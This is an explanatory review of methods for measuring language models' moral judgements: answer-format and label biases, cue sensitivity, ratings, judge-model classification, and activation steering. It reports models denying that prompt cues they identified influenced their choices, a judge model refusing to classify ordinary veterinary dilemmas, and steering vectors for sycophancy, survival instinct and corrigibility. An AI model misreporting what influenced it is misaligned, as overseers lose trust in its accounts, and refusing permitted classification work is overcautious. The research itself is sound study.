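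The shifts are far larger than chance variation. The low share of uneven responses on DailyDilemmas is harder to interpret. Its options express different values, so an even split between them doesn't clearly mean neutrality.

In one example, DeepSeek had to choose between saving five young people and six old people. Without a cue, it tended to save the larger group. It saved the young in five of eight runs when the cue favoured them, and in six of eight when the cue favoured the old.

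Averages can hide a lack of sensitivity as well as a bias, so a neutral score in this study does not necessarily mean that the model's individual choices were uncertain. Each demographic group was the larger one equally often. A model that always saved more people would therefore choose men and women about equally, even though its choice in almost every comparison was firm.

Huang assumes symmetric shifts, so under Huang's curve opposite influences of equal strength change the gap between the logits by the same amount, m/s, in opposite directions. Blandfort and colleagues measured responses to cues on this scale and often found them unequal. The comparison is indirect, because a cue favours an answer that the model's response can match or oppose, while the order of two options does not. When models reasoned and then moved against a cue, their reasoning often mentioned fairness or discrimination.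 Some sensitivity to cues may be appropriate, for instance when the cue is credible evidence.

When models chose whom to save, reasoning reduced the effect of appeals based on the user's preference, emotion or an assigned role by an average of 65%. But it more than tripled the effect of the three examples, which the models often treated as evidence of a hidden rule they were supposed to follow.

The models also could not reliably report these influences. After a sample of choices, Blandfort and colleagues asked the models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them. In 78% of the cases where a cue had a significant effect in the opposite direction to the one it suggested, the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice.

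## Which ways of asking recover the judgement?

To keep the answer format from determining a model's moral answer, researchers can average over formats, estimate the format's effect and subtract it, ask for numerical ratings, or let the model answer in its own words. On recent models, ratings and free-text answers agree closely with a well-balanced average. But a model that judges a dilemma evenly balanced can get the same middling average or rating as one whose answers don't depend on the dilemma, so evaluators also need to look at how the answers vary.

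### Averaging over orders and phrasings

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi et al., 2023) gave 28 models a survey called MoralChoice. In 687 of its scenarios one action is clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of hitting them. The other 680 are ambiguous, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. The models saw each scenario in six forms, using three question templates with the two actions in either order. One template asks for the letter A or B, another asks the model to repeat the action it chooses, and the third asks whether it prefers one action to the other.

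For each question form, Scherrer and colleagues sampled five answers to each clear scenario and ten to each ambiguous one. They matched each answer to an action and calculated how often the model chose each action. The marginal action likelihood is the unweighted average of these frequencies over the six forms.

This method assumes that format effects cancel across the chosen forms. An indifferent model and one that always picks the first option both average 50%, so Scherrer and colleagues add two measures. Consistency compares the answers in each form with the average over all forms, and equals 1 when every form gives the same distribution. Uncertainty is the average entropy within a form, which is 0 when the model never varies its answer within a form and 1 when it splits evenly.

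The table applies these measures to three invented respondents choosing between actions X and Y. The last respondent would choose X 73% of the time if the format had no effect, but listing an option first adds 3 to its logit.

| Respondent | Chooses X when X is first | Chooses X when X is second | Average | Consistency | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
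| Indifferent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Prefers X, but drawn to the first option | 98% | 12% | 55% | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Consistency and uncertainty distinguish the respondent that always picks the first option from the indifferent one. Averaging also removes most of the last respondent's preference, shrinking it from 73% to 55%.

Real models showed a similar contrast. Six of the smallest models in MoralChoice were unusually uncertain even on the clear scenarios when their answers were averaged across forms of the question. Three of them, all from OpenAI, gave confident answers that changed with the form. Scherrer and colleagues read these answers and found that both the order of the options and the template affected them. The other three, from Google and BigScience, were fairly consistent across forms but uncertain within each one.

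An average also depends on which question forms the evaluator includes. If a model chooses an action 80% of the time under two forms and 20% under a third, the average is 60%. Adding a close variant of the third form would lower it to 50%. Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the forms differently can lead to different conclusions. They also record 50% whenever a model gives no valid answer to a form, which makes a refusal look like indifference.

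Sauter and Schirmer used the same six question forms on 302 of the ambiguous scenarios and collected ten answers to each form. A language model classified the answers that simple rules could not match to an action. For 19 of the 22 models tested, the median probability of choosing the rule-breaking action was below 50%, whereas most models in the 2023 survey had been uncertain. A fixed preference for the first option could not produce this tendency. The comparison with the 2023 survey is only approximate because the newer study used fewer than half of the ambiguous scenarios.

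In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) treat order effects as evidence about preferences. They ask models to choose between pairs of outcomes in both orders, then fit a utility for each outcome, a number for how much the model values it. If a model picks a different outcome when the order is swapped, each outcome averages 50% and the fit treats the model as indifferent. They argue that always choosing the same position may be how a model expresses indifference when it can answer only A or B. A person offered two identical cups might likewise always take the one on the left.

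But the respondent in the table who prefers X also reverses its choice most of the time. A reversal shows that position outweighed the preference, either because the preference is weak or because the position effect is strong. Confusion can also cause reversals. OpenAI's small models changed their answers with the order of the options even on clear scenarios, and they probably weren't indifferent to whether a driver hits a pedestrian. Offering a "no preference" option or asking for a rating of each outcome on its own would help test whether reversals reflect indifference.

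### Subtracting a preference for the label

Asking a four-option question in every order means asking it 24 times. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) propose a correction that takes less computation. They tested 20 models on exam questions and concluded that the models' apparent preference for certain positions came mainly from a preference for certain option letters. The bias usually fell when they removed the letters and had the models choose the text of an option. Some models also had a position bias, but it varied by model and task.

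Their method, PriDe, estimates a prior for each label, the probability the model gives it regardless of the option beside it. The evaluator moves the options between labels on a small sample of questions and averages each label's log-probability over the arrangements. This cancels the effect of the options' content and leaves the prior. The evaluator then removes the prior from the answers to the remaining questions, each of which the model needs to answer only once.

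In the antidote case, suppose a model gives A a probability of 90% when A means keeping the promise and 60% when A means breaking it. The gaps between the logits of A and B are 2.20 and 0.41, so the average gap in favour of A is 1.30. Subtracting this average from each gap gives a 71% probability of keeping the promise in both arrangements. If the model then gives A a probability of 70% on a new dilemma, the same correction lowers it to 39% and changes the verdict from A to B.

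In this example, A is always on the top line, so the estimated prior includes any preference for that position. The correction can still work without separating this from a preference for the letter A, if the new question has the same layout.

The method assumes that the prior is the same for the sample and the remaining questions. If the estimated gap is 0.3 too large, an evenly balanced case comes out at 43%, and there is no answer key to check the result against.

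Huang later measured how much label preferences can vary within one model. On a scale where 1 means the label always decides the answer, Opus 5 without reasoning favoured B over A by 0.32 and a minus sign over a plus sign by 0.31. Its preference between the labels 1 and 2 was only 0.01. The preference for B disappeared with maximum reasoning. Correcting answers with a prior estimated for one set of labels or one reasoning setting may therefore make them worse in another.

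PriDe also needs the probabilities of the labels, which companies don't always provide. Scherrer and colleagues could not get them directly for GPT-4 or Claude v1.3, so they relied on sampled answers. Sampling works poorly for this correction when a model almost always gives the same answer. If it answers A ten times out of ten, the evaluator can't tell whether the true probability is 95% or 99.99%, which imply very different logit gaps.

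### Asking for ratings

An evaluator can avoid choices between two options by having the model rate each course of action separately. One of Huang's prompts asks how morally acceptable an action is, from 0 for totally unacceptable to 10 for totally acceptable. There are 24 versions, which combine:

- a scale of 0 to 10 or 0 to 100;
- a question about whether the action is acceptable, is right or should be done;
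- a scale on which high numbers mean approval or disapproval;
- the action that breaks the rule or the alternative.

Each version goes to the model in a fresh conversation. Huang converts every rating to an acceptability score from 0 to 1 and calculates the stance as

θ = average acceptability of breaking the rule − average acceptability of the alternative.

If a model's ratings average 0.7 for breaking the promise to the first patient and 0.4 for keeping it, its stance is the difference, +0.3. Subtracting removes the effect of a tendency to rate everything highly, and reversing the scale balances out a preference for large numbers. A model that always answers 7 out of 10 gets an acceptability of 0.7 on one scale and 0.3 on the reversed scale. Both actions therefore average 0.5, and its stance is zero.

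The versions form 12 pairs, each with a rating of both actions, and each pair gives its own estimate of the stance. Huang measures how far these estimates spread after removing the variation expected from repeated sampling. The average spread ranged from 0.10 to 0.21 across the 23 configurations, with a median of 0.14. In every configuration, the stances on different dilemmas covered at least 1.35 points of the two-point scale. The ratings therefore separate dilemmas with strongly positive stances from those with strongly negative ones, but the sign of a stance near zero can depend on the wording. For example, one dilemma had a stance of −0.16 and a spread of 0.40 for GPT-5.4-mini at high reasoning effort.

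Asking the same question again would do little to reduce this uncertainty. In the median configuration, only about 10% of the variation between versions came from repeated sampling. The choice between "acceptable", "right" and "should" mattered most, while the length of the scale hardly mattered. Some of this variation may be reasonable, because whether an act is acceptable and whether someone should do it are different questions.

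Huang contrasts the spread with the yes-no bias, which reaches 0.91 in Sonnet 4.5, and argues that when the two methods disagree, the yes/no format is more likely to be the source of the problem. The contrast is good evidence that ratings are less sensitive to format, but it doesn't show that they are correct, because an error shared by every version would not increase the spread. For example, a model that always answered 7 would have no spread and a stance of zero on every dilemma.

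The open-weight model Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B came closer to this failure than the models in the main study. Without reasoning, only 28% of the variation in its stance estimates came from differences between dilemmas, compared with 79% to 97% for those models. Huang attributes part of its apparent coherence to indifference. When the model reasoned first, its ratings varied more and followed the other models' ordering of the dilemmas more closely.

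A model may also refuse to give a number. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sometimes discussed a dilemma but declined to rate it, and most of these responses concerned assisted suicide. Dropping these responses mostly removes answers on that topic, so the missing data are not random. A stance of zero can also mean either that both actions seem fine or that both seem terrible, and an evaluator may care about the difference.

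### Letting the model answer in its own words

Huang also asked for decisions in free text. In one of the twelve versions, the model had to state the single course of action it would take and could not answer with yes, no or a letter. A second language model (the judge model) classified each response as choosing to break the rule, choosing to follow it or making no clear commitment.

Two judges, one from the Claude Opus family and one from the GPT family, classified 23,035 responses from 21 configurations. They recorded the same definite choice for 97.5% of the responses. When both judges scored a response, they agreed 99.3% of the time. All 159 disagreements were about whether the response had made a choice, and almost half came from a single dilemma.

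The method assumes that a judge reports the choice in the text without adding its own bias. Judges also choose from a list of labelled options, so Huang tested this assumption by reversing the list and trying neutral labels. In nearly 7,000 such checks, the judges never reclassified a response from breaking the rule to following it, or vice versa.

Two language models can still make the same mistake, so Huang also classified 120 responses, chosen mostly for their difficulty, without seeing the judges' verdicts. Huang's verdicts matched the Opus judge's on 88% of the responses it had scored and the GPT judge's on 78%. Again, nearly all the disagreements were about whether the response made a choice. When Huang classified 25 of the responses a second time, 88% of the verdicts stayed the same, so people also find it hard to tell a choice from a non-choice. Huang designed the study and was the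 only person to check the verdicts, so this is limited evidence of how other readers would classify the responses.

Refusals by the judge can distort the results more than disagreements between judges. The Opus judge refused to classify 294 responses, all about two veterinary dilemmas. The GPT judge classified 291 of them as favouring breaking the rule, so an evaluator who used only Opus and dropped its refusals would have undercounted support for breaking the rule.

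Free text removes the printed labels, but an instruction to name a single course of action still forces a choice. Even if a model's judgement of the antidote case is evenly balanced, it may write that it would treat the five new patients, and the judge will correctly record a commitment. The 97.5% figure therefore does not measure conviction. Evaluators can learn more by rewording the question and checking whether the model makes the same choice.

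### What agreement between the methods leaves open

Huang compared the free-text decisions with the ratings, dilemma by dilemma. The median correlation across configurations was 0.87, with a range from 0.77 to 0.94. Free text also had a median correlation of 0.87 with the counterbalanced yes/no answers. The lowest correlation with the yes/no answers was 0.70, for Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, which has the strongest yes-no bias in the study. In the same configuration, free text and ratings correlated at 0.84. We would expect this gap if a strong format effect makes the averaged yes/no answers reflect less of the preference, as in the table of invented respondents. Missing data may also have contributed, because Huang could decode fewer than half of this configuration's complete sets of yes/no questions.

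A high correlation means that two methods order the dilemmas similarly, but they can still disagree about the verdicts. If free text always came out 0.3 more favourable to breaking the rule than the ratings did, the correlation would be perfect, but the two methods would give opposite verdicts on many close cases. Each correlation also rests on at most 18 dilemmas, and those on which a model has a strong view raise it more than those near a tie, where format matters most.

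The methods also share possible sources of error. Huang kept the text of each story the same throughout, so a bias towards whichever course of action the story describes first could affect the ratings, the yes/no answers and the free text. The dilemmas are also well known, so the models may have seen them in training. A model that had memorised the usual answer to a dilemma could repeat it in every format. The methods would then agree, even if the model would judge an unfamiliar case with the same moral structure differently.

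## How is activation steering used to study moral answers?

Rewording a question often changes more than one thing. Replacing "approve" with "oppose", for example, reverses the question but also introduces a verb with its own associations. Activation steering keeps the prompt the same and changes the model's activations instead. A researcher compares the answers with and without the change, and any difference beyond sampling randomness must come from it. It is harder to establish what the change means.

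### Building and adding a vector

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) describe an early version of the method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They recorded a model's activations at one layer for a pair of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set from the other. Adding this difference, or steering vector, to the model's activations while it reads a new prompt shifts what it writes. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer, over 90% of continuations by GPT-2-XL, a small early model, contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering.

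One pair of prompts can differ in many ways besides the intended one. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore average over hundreds of pairs. Their method has four steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts, x⁺ and x⁻, that differ in the target behaviour. Each of their pairs repeats one multiple-choice question and ends with a different answer letter, one for the behaviour and one for its opposite.
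2. Run the model on every prompt and record the activation h at one layer and one token position, here the answer letter.
3. Subtract within each pair and average the differences over the N pairs: v = (1/N) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)].
4. Run the model on a new prompt and change its activations at the same layer: h ← h + αv. The dose α sets the strength, and a negative dose pushes away from the behaviour.

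Averaging removes only the differences that vary from pair to pair. If the answer showing the behaviour were always labelled A, for instance, v would also contain the difference between the letters A and B.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a researcher wants a vector for concern about the number of lives saved. The researcher writes two dilemmas, each with and without a sentence that stresses that number.

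| Pair | Activation with the sentence | Activation without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| 2 | (4, 3) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Average | | | v = (2, 0) |

The second number rose in one pair and fell in the other, so it cancels. The researcher then asks whether the doctor should break the promise about the antidote, and the activation is (0, −1). If the later layers add the two numbers to get the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", the difference without steering is −1, and the probability of "yes" is 27%. A dose of 1 changes the activation to (2, −1) and the difference to 1, which raises the probability to 73%. A dose of −1 instead lowers it to 5%.

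### What a changed answer can show

The rise from 27% to 73% shows that v can change the answer. Calling v "concern for lives" suggests two further claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Changing a model's answer by steering along v doesn't show that the model uses this direction when nobody steers it. Strong enough steering might change the answer through a mechanism that plays no part in the model's ordinary judgements. To support the claim that the model ordinarily uses v, a researcher could remove the part of the activation that lies along v and check whether the number of lives then has less effect on the model's answers.

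The other possibility is that the direction represents concern for lives. If so, v should affect the answer when the options save different numbers of people, whichever letter or word labels each option. A vector for the word "yes" would also have raised endorsement of breaking the promise, without representing any moral value.

Researchers commonly use two controls to rule out simpler explanations. The first replaces v with a random vector of equal length, to test whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, for example by disrupting the model so much that it defaults to one word. The second fixes the vector, layer, token position and dose before testing any new answer format, so that researchers can't report only the setting that worked best. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses both. Panickssery and colleagues chose their best layer using the test questions,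 so the effects they report may be somewhat inflated.

Moving the logit gap more than a random vector does is only weak evidence about what v means. In two dimensions, half of all random vectors as long as v would move the gap at least as much as v does. But Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector is almost at right angles to any given direction. Its cosine with that direction (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) is typically about 1/64. A vector for formal language might therefore also move the gap more than a random vector does, even on a moral question. The control rules out general disturbance as the explanation, but not the possibility that v carries some other meaning.

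A reversed-sign test compares a positive dose of the steering vector v with an equal negative one. If v works as intended, the two should move the answer in opposite directions. Panickssery and colleagues' results for Llama 2 13B Chat include passes and a failure. Each figure is the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, averaged over 50 test questions.

| Behaviour | Dose −1 | No steering | Dose +1 |
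|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting changes to itself) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Both doses lowered sycophancy, so this vector did not move it both up and down, at least in this model and on these questions. The unequal steps in the other rows matter less, because a probability near 0 or 1 has little room to change.

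The reversed-sign test rules out effects that push the answer in the same direction whatever the vector's sign, such as a general drift towards "no". It does not show what the vector represents. In the two-dimensional example, every vector that changes the answer passes, including random ones, because reversing a vector reverses its effect on the sum. A vector for the letter A could also pass, since its reverse would favour B.

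### Different vectors, same behaviour

In the same example, the later layers' output depends only on the sum of the two numbers, so the vector (−1, 3) also adds 2 to the logit gap and produces the same answers as v at every dose. However, its cosine with v is −0.32, so it points partly the opposite way. A researcher who saw only the answers could not tell which vector, if either, was the model's own representation of concern for lives.

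Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument in general form. They call a steering vector non-identifiable when other vectors, pointing in different directions, produce the same outputs. If J is the matrix that converts a small change in the activations into a change in the logits, and v₀ is a direction with Jv₀ = 0, then

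J(v + v₀) = Jv.

Adding any amount of v₀ to the steering vector therefore doesn't change the output. The proof assumes that at least one direction with this property exists, and it relies on a linear approximation that is most accurate when the steering is weak.

The number of inert directions depends on what the researcher measures. If the researcher measures only the gap between the logits of A and B on one prompt, all but one of Llama's 4,096 dimensions are inert under this approximation. Each additional dilemma or answer format can rule out some of the vectors that fitted the earlier results. This is a reason to test a moral vector on several formats even when it works well on one.

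Venkatesh and Kurapath also ran experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using vectors for five traits such as politeness and formality, none of them specifically moral. When they added a random vector at right angles to v, the trait scores given by classifiers differed on average by about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the 0.2 that Venkatesh and Kurapath treat as negligible. They also built a second vector for each trait by another method. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, but the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

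These experiments are less convincing than the mathematics. The added vectors had a length of 1, which may be small compared with v, and the two sentiment vectors could have scored alike because neither had much effect. In a separate test, the added vectors were as long as v, and the logits changed considerably. For truthfulness in Qwen, steering moved the logits by a distance of 113, and the supposedly inert addition moved them by a further 118. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that replacing v with a random vector moved the logits even more, but this is unsurprising because the replacement removes the effect of v and adds that of the random vector. The classifiers may have missed real changes in the output.

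### Steering a model's response to context

Sauter and Schirmer's study of context is the most detailed example here of steering applied to moral dilemmas. In one of their scenarios, a gang has kidnapped some hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. They vary the context in three ways:

- **Consequentialist:** killing the leader could also prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.
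- **Emotional:** the hostages' terrified screams can be heard on a recording.
- **Relational:** the hostages are "your family".

The two possible actions stay the same in every variation. GPT-4o wrote the variations, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. The final set has 269 consequentialist, 138 emotional and 178 relational variations.

Sauter and Schirmer measure sensitivity as the probability of choosing the rule-breaking action with the context minus the probability without it. They average each probability over the MoralChoice templates and both orders of the actions. Across the 22 models, most shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points, and consequentialist context had the largest average effect. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, relational context had the largest effect (12.2 points) and consequentialist context the smallest (8.3).

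Some of the context also made the scenarios longer. The average description had 36 words without context, 46 with consequentialist context and 49 with emotional context. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant changes, so part of these shifts could come from the extra text. The relational shifts are harder to explain by length, because descriptions with relational context averaged 38 words.

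They built steering vectors for one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 106 training scenarios, they subtracted the activation at the last token of the prompt without context from the activation with it. They then took a weighted average,

v = Σ wᵢ [h(with contextᵢ) − h(withoutᵢ)] / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the increase in the probability of the rule-breaking action when the context was present. A scenario with a 30-point increase counts three times as much as one with a 10-point increase, and scenarios with no increase count for nothing. During steering they added αv at every token position and rescaled each activation to its original length.

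The prompts for building the vectors all used the answer labels A and B, which gave better control than a mixture of templates. Sauter and Schirmer do not say whether they swapped the order of the two actions in these prompts. The second action breaks the rule in 535 of the 544 scenarios from which they selected theirs, so without swapping, B would nearly always have meant breaking the rule, and the weights would have favoured scenarios in which the context moved the model towards B. Their final test used all the templates and followed the main survey's procedure, which balances the order. A vector that only favoured B would have had little average effect there, so a bias towards B probably can't explain the results on its own.

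Sauter and Schirmer tested doses from −5 to +5 on 32 scenarios that they had not used to build the vectors. The table gives the shift towards rule-breaking in percentage points. The last two columns are calculated from Sauter and Schirmer's straight-line fits.

| Context | Shift without steering | Change per unit of dose | Shift at −5 | Shift at +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 8.9 | 2.2 | −2.1 | 19.9 |
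| Emotional | 2.4 | 2.6 | −10.6 | 15.4 |
| Relational | 5.8 | 1.7 | −2.7 | 14.3 |

All three vectors pass the reversed-sign test. Sauter and Schirmer also compared steering with written instructions to emphasise or ignore the context. A dose of +5 amplified the shift more than the instructions did for every type of context. The instructions muted the shift more than steering did only for consequentialist context. They report no random-vector control. Steering lowered scores on tests of general ability and ethics by 1 to 3 points on average, though some losses were larger. At a dose of −5, the emotional vector cut accuracy on a test of commonsense moral judgement from 70.8% to 58.6%.

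One of Sauter and Schirmer's results suggests that steering mostly changes the model's general willingness to break rules, although they conclude that it controls the model's sensitivity to context. When they added the consequentialist, emotional and relational vectors to scenarios without any context, rule-breaking rose by 2.5, 2.8 and 2.0 points per unit of dose, respectively. These increases are slightly larger than those in the table.

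The shifts in the table compare a steered scenario with context to an unsteered one without it. Someone who deployed the steered model would probably apply the same dose to every prompt, so the probabilities with and without context would rise or fall together. For consequentialist context, the fitted lines put the gap at 11.0 points at a dose of −5 and 8.0 at +5. The dose meant to reduce sensitivity to context would leave it roughly unchanged or slightly higher.

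### Steering moral profiles

Other researchers have tried to steer the general moral outlook a model expresses. In 2024, Tlaie introduced SARA, a method that moves activations towards those produced by one prompt and away from those of another. The size of the change depends on how closely the model's response already resembles each of them. Tlaie applied SARA to Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, and sorted the steered responses by ethical school. With the same prompts, SARA caused fewer unwanted shifts towards other schools than Turner and colleagues' method did.

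In one of Tlaie's examples, the model gave the same advice whichever way it was steered, to report a parent who had committed a crime, but it argued from duty in one case and from consequences in the other. A yes/no question would have shown no effect. The responses were written arguments, so there were no answer labels to vary. But steering could have added the vocabulary of an ethical school without changing how the model weighed the case, and a classifier might not detect the difference.

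In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) tested whether steering could change one moral concern at a time. Their questionnaire has six items for each of five "foundations" (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity). Respondents rate each item from 1 to 6, so each foundation's score ranges from 6 to 36.

Before steering, six open-weight models answered the questionnaire with the scale in its normal order and reversed. Reversing the scale cut Qwen3-8B's chance of passing two attention checks from 99% to about 30%, which suggests that it was responding to the digits more than to their meanings. The steering runs used only the normal scale, so they can't separate a change in moral emphasis from a change in preference for certain digits.

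Andersen and Dichas built the loyalty vector from a single pair of sentences, one about being deeply loyal to family, group and country and one about betraying them without hesitation. They applied it at layer 15 with a dose of 5 in either direction. The results for Gemma 4 E4B, another small Google model, were as follows:

| Condition | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
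| No steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Towards loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
| Towards betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Average Norwegian respondent | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 |

The positive dose raised loyalty, but it raised authority and purity even more. The negative dose should have lowered loyalty but raised it by a point. Both doses pulled the five scores closer together, which looks more like a loss of distinctions between the items than a change of values. A random-vector control could have shown whether any disturbance of this size has the same effect, but Andersen and Dichas don't report one.

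The flattening also made Gemma seem more human by one measure, so the betrayal vector would count as a success if judged by that measure alone. Gemma's distance from the average Norwegian, adjusted for how much people's scores vary, fell from 5.42 without steering to 1.87 when the model was steered towards betrayal.

These failures involved one simple way of building a steering vector. Andersen and Dichas used a single pair of sentences, did not search for the best layer, and chose the steering strength on NorMistral-7B, a model that had failed the attention checks. A vector averaged over many pairs might separate the foundations better.

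## How do answer letters and positions get into a steering vector?

A steering vector can encode an answer letter as well as its meaning if the letter always has the same meaning in the prompts used to build the vector. A vector meant to make a model judge behaviour as "expected" may then push the model towards the letter C, even in prompts where C means "normal". Balancing the letters across meanings when building the vector reduces the problem, but steering may still work better for some letters than for others.

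### How a letter gets into the average

Suppose a researcher wants a vector that moves a model's judgement from "taboo" to "expected". As a simplification, treat each activation as a sum of three parts,

h = q + m + l,

where q comes from the question, m from the meaning of the answer and l from its label. If "expected" is always C and "taboo" is always A, the average difference is

v = (m_expected − m_taboo) + (l_C − l_A).

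The question parts drop out, but the letter difference is the same in every pair, so adding more pairs does not shrink it.

Swapping the letters in some pairs shrinks it. If a share p of the pairs has "expected" as C and "taboo" as A, and the other pairs have the reverse, then

v = (m_expected − m_taboo) + (2p − 1)(l_C − l_A).

At p = 0.5 the letter difference disappears. At p = 0.6 a fifth of it remains, and if the letter difference is five times as long as the meaning difference, that fifth is as long as the meaning difference itself. Tossing a coin for each pair balances the letters only approximately. With 100 pairs, typically about a tenth of the letter difference remains, and with 400 pairs about a twentieth. A researcher can avoid this by using each arrangement for exactly half of the pairs. The same algebra applies to lines on the page and to answer words such as "yes".

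A steering vector can encode the answer letter even when the prompt stops before the answer. Panickssery and colleagues recorded activations at the answer letter itself. If the prompt ends with "Answer:" instead, the activation partly reflects the letter the model is about to write, so the vector's letter component comes from the model's own upcoming answer.

Agreement between the pairs does not rule out a letter difference in the steering vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the differences from individual pairs point in a similar direction to their average, as measured by the cosine. But a letter difference shared by all the pairs also raises this cosine. Suppose each pair's difference contains a shared meaning part of length 1 and unrelated noise of length 3, at right angles to each other. The typical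 cosine with the average is then 0.32. Adding the same letter difference of length 3 to every pair, at right angles to both, raises it to 0.73, although the pairs agree no more about the meaning than before.

A test on logic questions shows how misleading a contaminated vector can be. In Yuan and Vlachos (2026), *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct labelled every inference "entailment" (valid), so it missed every contradiction. Yuan and Vlachos built a vector from the difference between the model's successes and failures, which was also a difference between the two labels. Accuracy rose to 100% when they applied the vector only to the kinds of question the model had failed, but fell from 99.6% to 40.4% on kinds it already handled, because the model now labelled many valid inferences as contradictions. Both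 results fit a general push towards "contradiction", but the first alone would have suggested that the vector had repaired the model's reasoning.

### Balanced letters, uneven steering

Researchers tried early on to prevent the letter problem. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) followed Panickssery and colleagues' method but randomised which letter stood for the target behaviour, with A and B each used in half the examples. They also balanced "Yes" and "No" answers. They built vectors from 40 sets of questions, including sets on whether the model subscribes to utilitarianism or to deontology, and tested them mainly on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat.

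Their measure, steerability, is the slope of a line fitted to the logit gap between the target answer and its alternative at seven doses from −1.5 to 1.5. For example, if the gap rises from −1 at a dose of −1 to 3 at a dose of 1, the steerability is 2. A negative slope means the vector moves the answer the wrong way, which happened on almost half of the questions in several of the question sets.

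Tan and colleagues then grouped the questions by the letter and word that stood for the target answer. Although the training examples were balanced, average steerability often differed greatly between groups. Steering generally worked better when the target answer was "Yes" than when it was "No". The letter that worked better depended on the topic. It was B for questions about accepting a change to a neutral goal and A for a set about self-awareness.

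How much these features explained also depended on the topic. They accounted for much of the variation in steerability between questions in some question sets but left most of it unexplained in others, so letters and answer words are only one source of unreliable steering.

Tan and colleagues call this pattern steerability bias and distinguish it from an ordinary preference for a letter. A model that always favours B by the same amount has a higher logit for B at every dose, but the slope is unchanged. Suppose a vector for utilitarianism has a slope of 2 when the utilitarian answer is B and −0.5 when it is A. The average is 0.75, so the vector seems to work, but it makes the model less utilitarian on half the questions. Subtracting the model's usual preference for B from its answers would not fix this.

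A balanced vector could still behave this way because steering must ultimately change which letter the model picks. The same vector can raise B on one question and A on the next only if the layers after the steering point match the added meaning to the right letter. If earlier layers have already done most of that matching, the meaning is added too late. Tan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits later results on where letter effects appear in a model.

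### Freezing the vector and moving the labels

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether answer letters get into a steering vector. They built vectors with one fixed set of labels and then changed the labels. They used NormBank, a collection of social norms that classifies behaviour as taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. For example, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef. Many of these norms are conventions with little moral weight, so the test covers social judgement in general, not just moral judgement.

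Each training pair described the same behaviour in the same setting and differed only in the context that changed its label. Gao and colleagues built three vectors for each model, from taboo to normal, from taboo to expected and from normal to expected, with up to 2,048 pairs per vector. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the training prompts, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, and the options appeared in that order. They recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, about three-quarters of the way through the layers.

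They then froze the vector and its settings, and changed how the answers were labelled and arranged on new test cases. A steering effect could follow three different things:

- **Semantic-label following:** steering favours whichever label now stands for the target meaning.
- **Extraction-index following:** steering favours the label whose place in its sequence matches the target's original label. A, X and 1 all come first in their sequences, so they share an index, as do C, Z and 3.
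- **Extraction-row following:** steering favours whichever label now appears on the line where the target originally appeared.

One of their examples uses the labels X, Y and Z and also rearranges the lines:

| Line on the page | Label | Place in X, Y, Z | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z | Third | Normal |
| 2 | X | First | Expected |
| 3 | Y | Second | Taboo |

In the original prompt, the taboo option was A on line 1 and the expected option was C on line 3, so the vector from taboo to expected also pointed from the first label to the third and from line 1 to line 3. With the new labels and order, if the vector's effect follows meaning, it will raise X (expected) relative to Y (taboo). If it follows label order, it will raise Z (the third label) relative to X (the first). If it follows the line, it will raise Y (line 3) relative to Z (line 1).

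Gao and colleagues' first test reassigned the meanings of A, B and C but left the letters on their original lines. In one arrangement, A meant "expected", B meant "taboo" and C meant "normal". If a vector from taboo to expected tracks meaning, it should raise A relative to B. If it tracks the letter or position instead, it will raise C relative to A, which moves the model from "expected" to "normal".

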